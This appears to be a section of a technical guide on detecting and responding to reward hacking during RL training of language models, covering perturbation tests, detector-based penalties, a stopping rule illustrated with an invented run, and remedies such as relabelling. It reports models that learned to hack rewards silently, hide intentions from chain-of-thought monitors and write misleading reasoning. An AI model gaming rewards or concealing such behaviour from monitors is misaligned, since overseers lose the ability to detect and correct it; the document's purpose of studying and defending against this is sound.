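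Controlled perturbation gives more direct evidence of what the reward depends on. The program edits an answer in a way that shouldn't affect its quality, such as removing a closing phrase or plain-text formatting, and scores it again. Suppose the mean reward has risen by 0.30 by step 300, and removing the last sentence lowers it by 0.01 for the starting policy's answers and by 0.15 for those at step 300. Then nearly half of the rise depends on the last sentence. A reference judge should also score both versions, in case the sentence contained something useful.

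Shihab and colleagues (2026) developed tests of this kind in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. Wang and colleagues note that this work covers DPO and systems other than language models, so it is unclear how well the tests work for GRPO with a rubric judge. Another method, from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2026), cuts off the policy's written reasoning at different points and makes the policy answer immediately. A policy that exploits a loophole may need very little of its reasoning to get a high reward, while one that solves the problem usually needs more. This method suits tasks with checkable answers.

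A perturbation test covers only the edits somebody thought of. It therefore works best as a second stage, after a log-reading agent or a distant cluster has indicated which feature to remove.

### Detectors used as training signals

Penalising the exploits that a detector finds can train the policy to use exploits that the detector misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rollouts use an exploit and the detector catches 90. Penalising those 90 makes answers like them rarer, but the other ten still earn a full reward, so training makes answers like those more common. The number of detections then falls whether the policy stops exploiting the reward or switches to a form that the detector misses. The uncertainty penalty has the same weakness, because wrong answers that the reward model scores confidently still earn a full reward.

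In October 2026, for example, Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and separate from any production model. During training, features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, while hacking-related words became 61 per cent rarer. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

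A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 per cent, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Hacking-related words fell much more sharply, which suggests that the model also became less explicit about the hacks it still mentioned, though the two figures may measure different things.

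In a comparable run after the model's reasoning was excluded from the penalty's input, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. At the end of the earlier run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning was still of some use, but a longer run might have reduced that share further. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

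*CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) had reported a similar problem. A language model that read an agent's reasoning detected reward hacking in coding tasks far better than one that saw only its actions and outputs, even when the monitor was weaker than the agent. Adding the monitor to the reward improved the agents at first, but under stronger optimisation they learned to hide their intentions while continuing to hack. A monitor added to the reward can therefore look useful in a short trial but become unreliable in a long run.

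Using a detector only to decide when to stop puts much less pressure on the policy than using it in the reward. Stopping means selecting from perhaps 30 checkpoints in a run, whereas training on a reward means selecting among thousands of rollouts at every step. The pressure builds up if a team repeats the run with new settings until the detector flags nothing. It is sensible to keep at least one detector and one reference measure out of both the reward and the choice of settings.

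### A stopping rule

None of these detectors is accurate enough to justify ending a run on its own, so it is best to base the decision on the reference measure and use alarms to prompt extra evaluations. A workable rule is to stop when the reference measure has fallen from its best value by more than sampling error can explain and has stayed that low for several evaluations.

In the following invented run, the team tests the policy every 20 steps on the same 500 problems, sampling eight answers to each. The standard error of the difference in accuracy between two checkpoints is then about 1 point, so the team stops the run when accuracy is more than 2 points below the best so far for three evaluations in a row.

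| Step | Mean reward | Accuracy | Below the best so far | Evaluations in a row beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.64 | 56.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 140 | 0.67 | 56.0% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 160 | 0.71 | 57.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 180 | 0.74 | 57.1% | 0.7 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.78 | 55.6% | 2.2 | 1 |
| 220 | 0.80 | 56.5% | 1.3 | 0 |
| 240 | 0.85 | 55.2% | 2.6 | 1 |
| 260 | 0.89 | 54.3% | 3.5 | 2 |
| 280 | 0.92 | 53.1% | 4.7 | 3 |

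The rule ends the invented run at step 280. A rule that needed only one evaluation would have ended it at step 200. That would have been correct here, but such a rule would often stop a run wrongly, because the highest of many noisy results is usually higher than the true accuracy. By a rough calculation, if true accuracy stayed constant for 30 evaluations, at least one would fall more than 2 points below the best so far in about 90% of runs, and three in a row would do so in 10% to 20%. Widening the limit to 3 points would make these false stops rare, but the invented run would then continue past step 280.

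Waiting for three evaluations adds at least 40 training steps. If the team has saved its checkpoints, this wastes some compute but doesn't harm the policy it will keep. Stopping too early can forfeit further improvement, unless the team also saved the optimiser's state and can resume. Waiting therefore makes sense in most runs, but a sudden collapse like the one in Hong and colleagues' fixed-reward run is an exception. A fall of more than 5 points at a single evaluation justifies pausing immediately and testing the same checkpoint again with newly generated answers.

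The rule won't stop a run if accuracy levels off while the reward keeps climbing, as in Run A in the first section. A second limit can cover this case, such as stopping when the best accuracy hasn't risen for a set number of evaluations. That number has to be large. In the healthy *JustRL* run, accuracy rose by about 30 points over 4,380 steps, or 1.4 points per 200 steps on average. With an evaluation every 20 steps, a limit that required a 2-point gain within ten evaluations could have stopped that run near its start.

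Writing down the stopping rule before training starts, including the reference measure, the limit and the number of evaluations, makes it harder to excuse each bad result while the reward is still rising. Readers of a report can check whether the team chose the final checkpoint by a rule set in advance or by picking the highest point on the curve.

### Responses to exploitation

The response that takes the fewest resources is to stop the run and keep an earlier checkpoint. In the invented run, that would be step 160 or a nearby checkpoint, chosen by sampling new answers from each. Stopping early would have preserved nearly all the gains in Hong and colleagues' fixed-reward run, but it can't improve a policy beyond its peak.

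Returning to an earlier checkpoint, such as step 160, is useful mainly if the reward is also changed. With the same reward model and settings, the reward model still has the weakness, and the policy may already be partway to exploiting it. Chance could delay the exploit, since onset varies between identical runs, but that is a weak reason for another run.

Of the four responses, only relabelling corrects the reward model. The team collects recent answers with high rewards, has people or a stronger judge label them, and retrains the reward model on these labels together with the old data. Before any further training, the team should score the saved exploits with the new reward model, which takes almost no compute. If it still ranks them above good answers, the relabelling has failed. Wolf and colleagues' results favour restarting the policy from the original model. The benefit of relabelling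 may be short-lived, as it was with Ye and Benton's scalar reward models, so the new run needs the same stopping rule.

Raising the KL penalty is much easier, since it changes one number and needs no labels. Gao and colleagues found that it acts mostly like stopping earlier. It can also make exploitation harder to see. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with open models in which policies trained with a KL penalty still learned to hack, but their written reasoning misleadingly described an attempt to solve the problem. This may be because the penalty keeps the reasoning close to the starting model's usual style, while the reward changes the few tokens that carry out the hack. The penalty also had some benefit, since policies trained without it misbehaved more outside the training task. A team that raises the penalty should judge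 the result by the outputs and the reference measure, and put less weight on reasoning that looks honest.

For the invented run, the natural first choice is to keep the checkpoint from around step 160. If 57.8 per cent isn't good enough, the next step should be to read 50 high-reward answers from step 280 that fail the reference measure. If they share a recognisable exploit, relabelling can target it. Otherwise, the cause may be one of the other training failures, which new labels might not fix.
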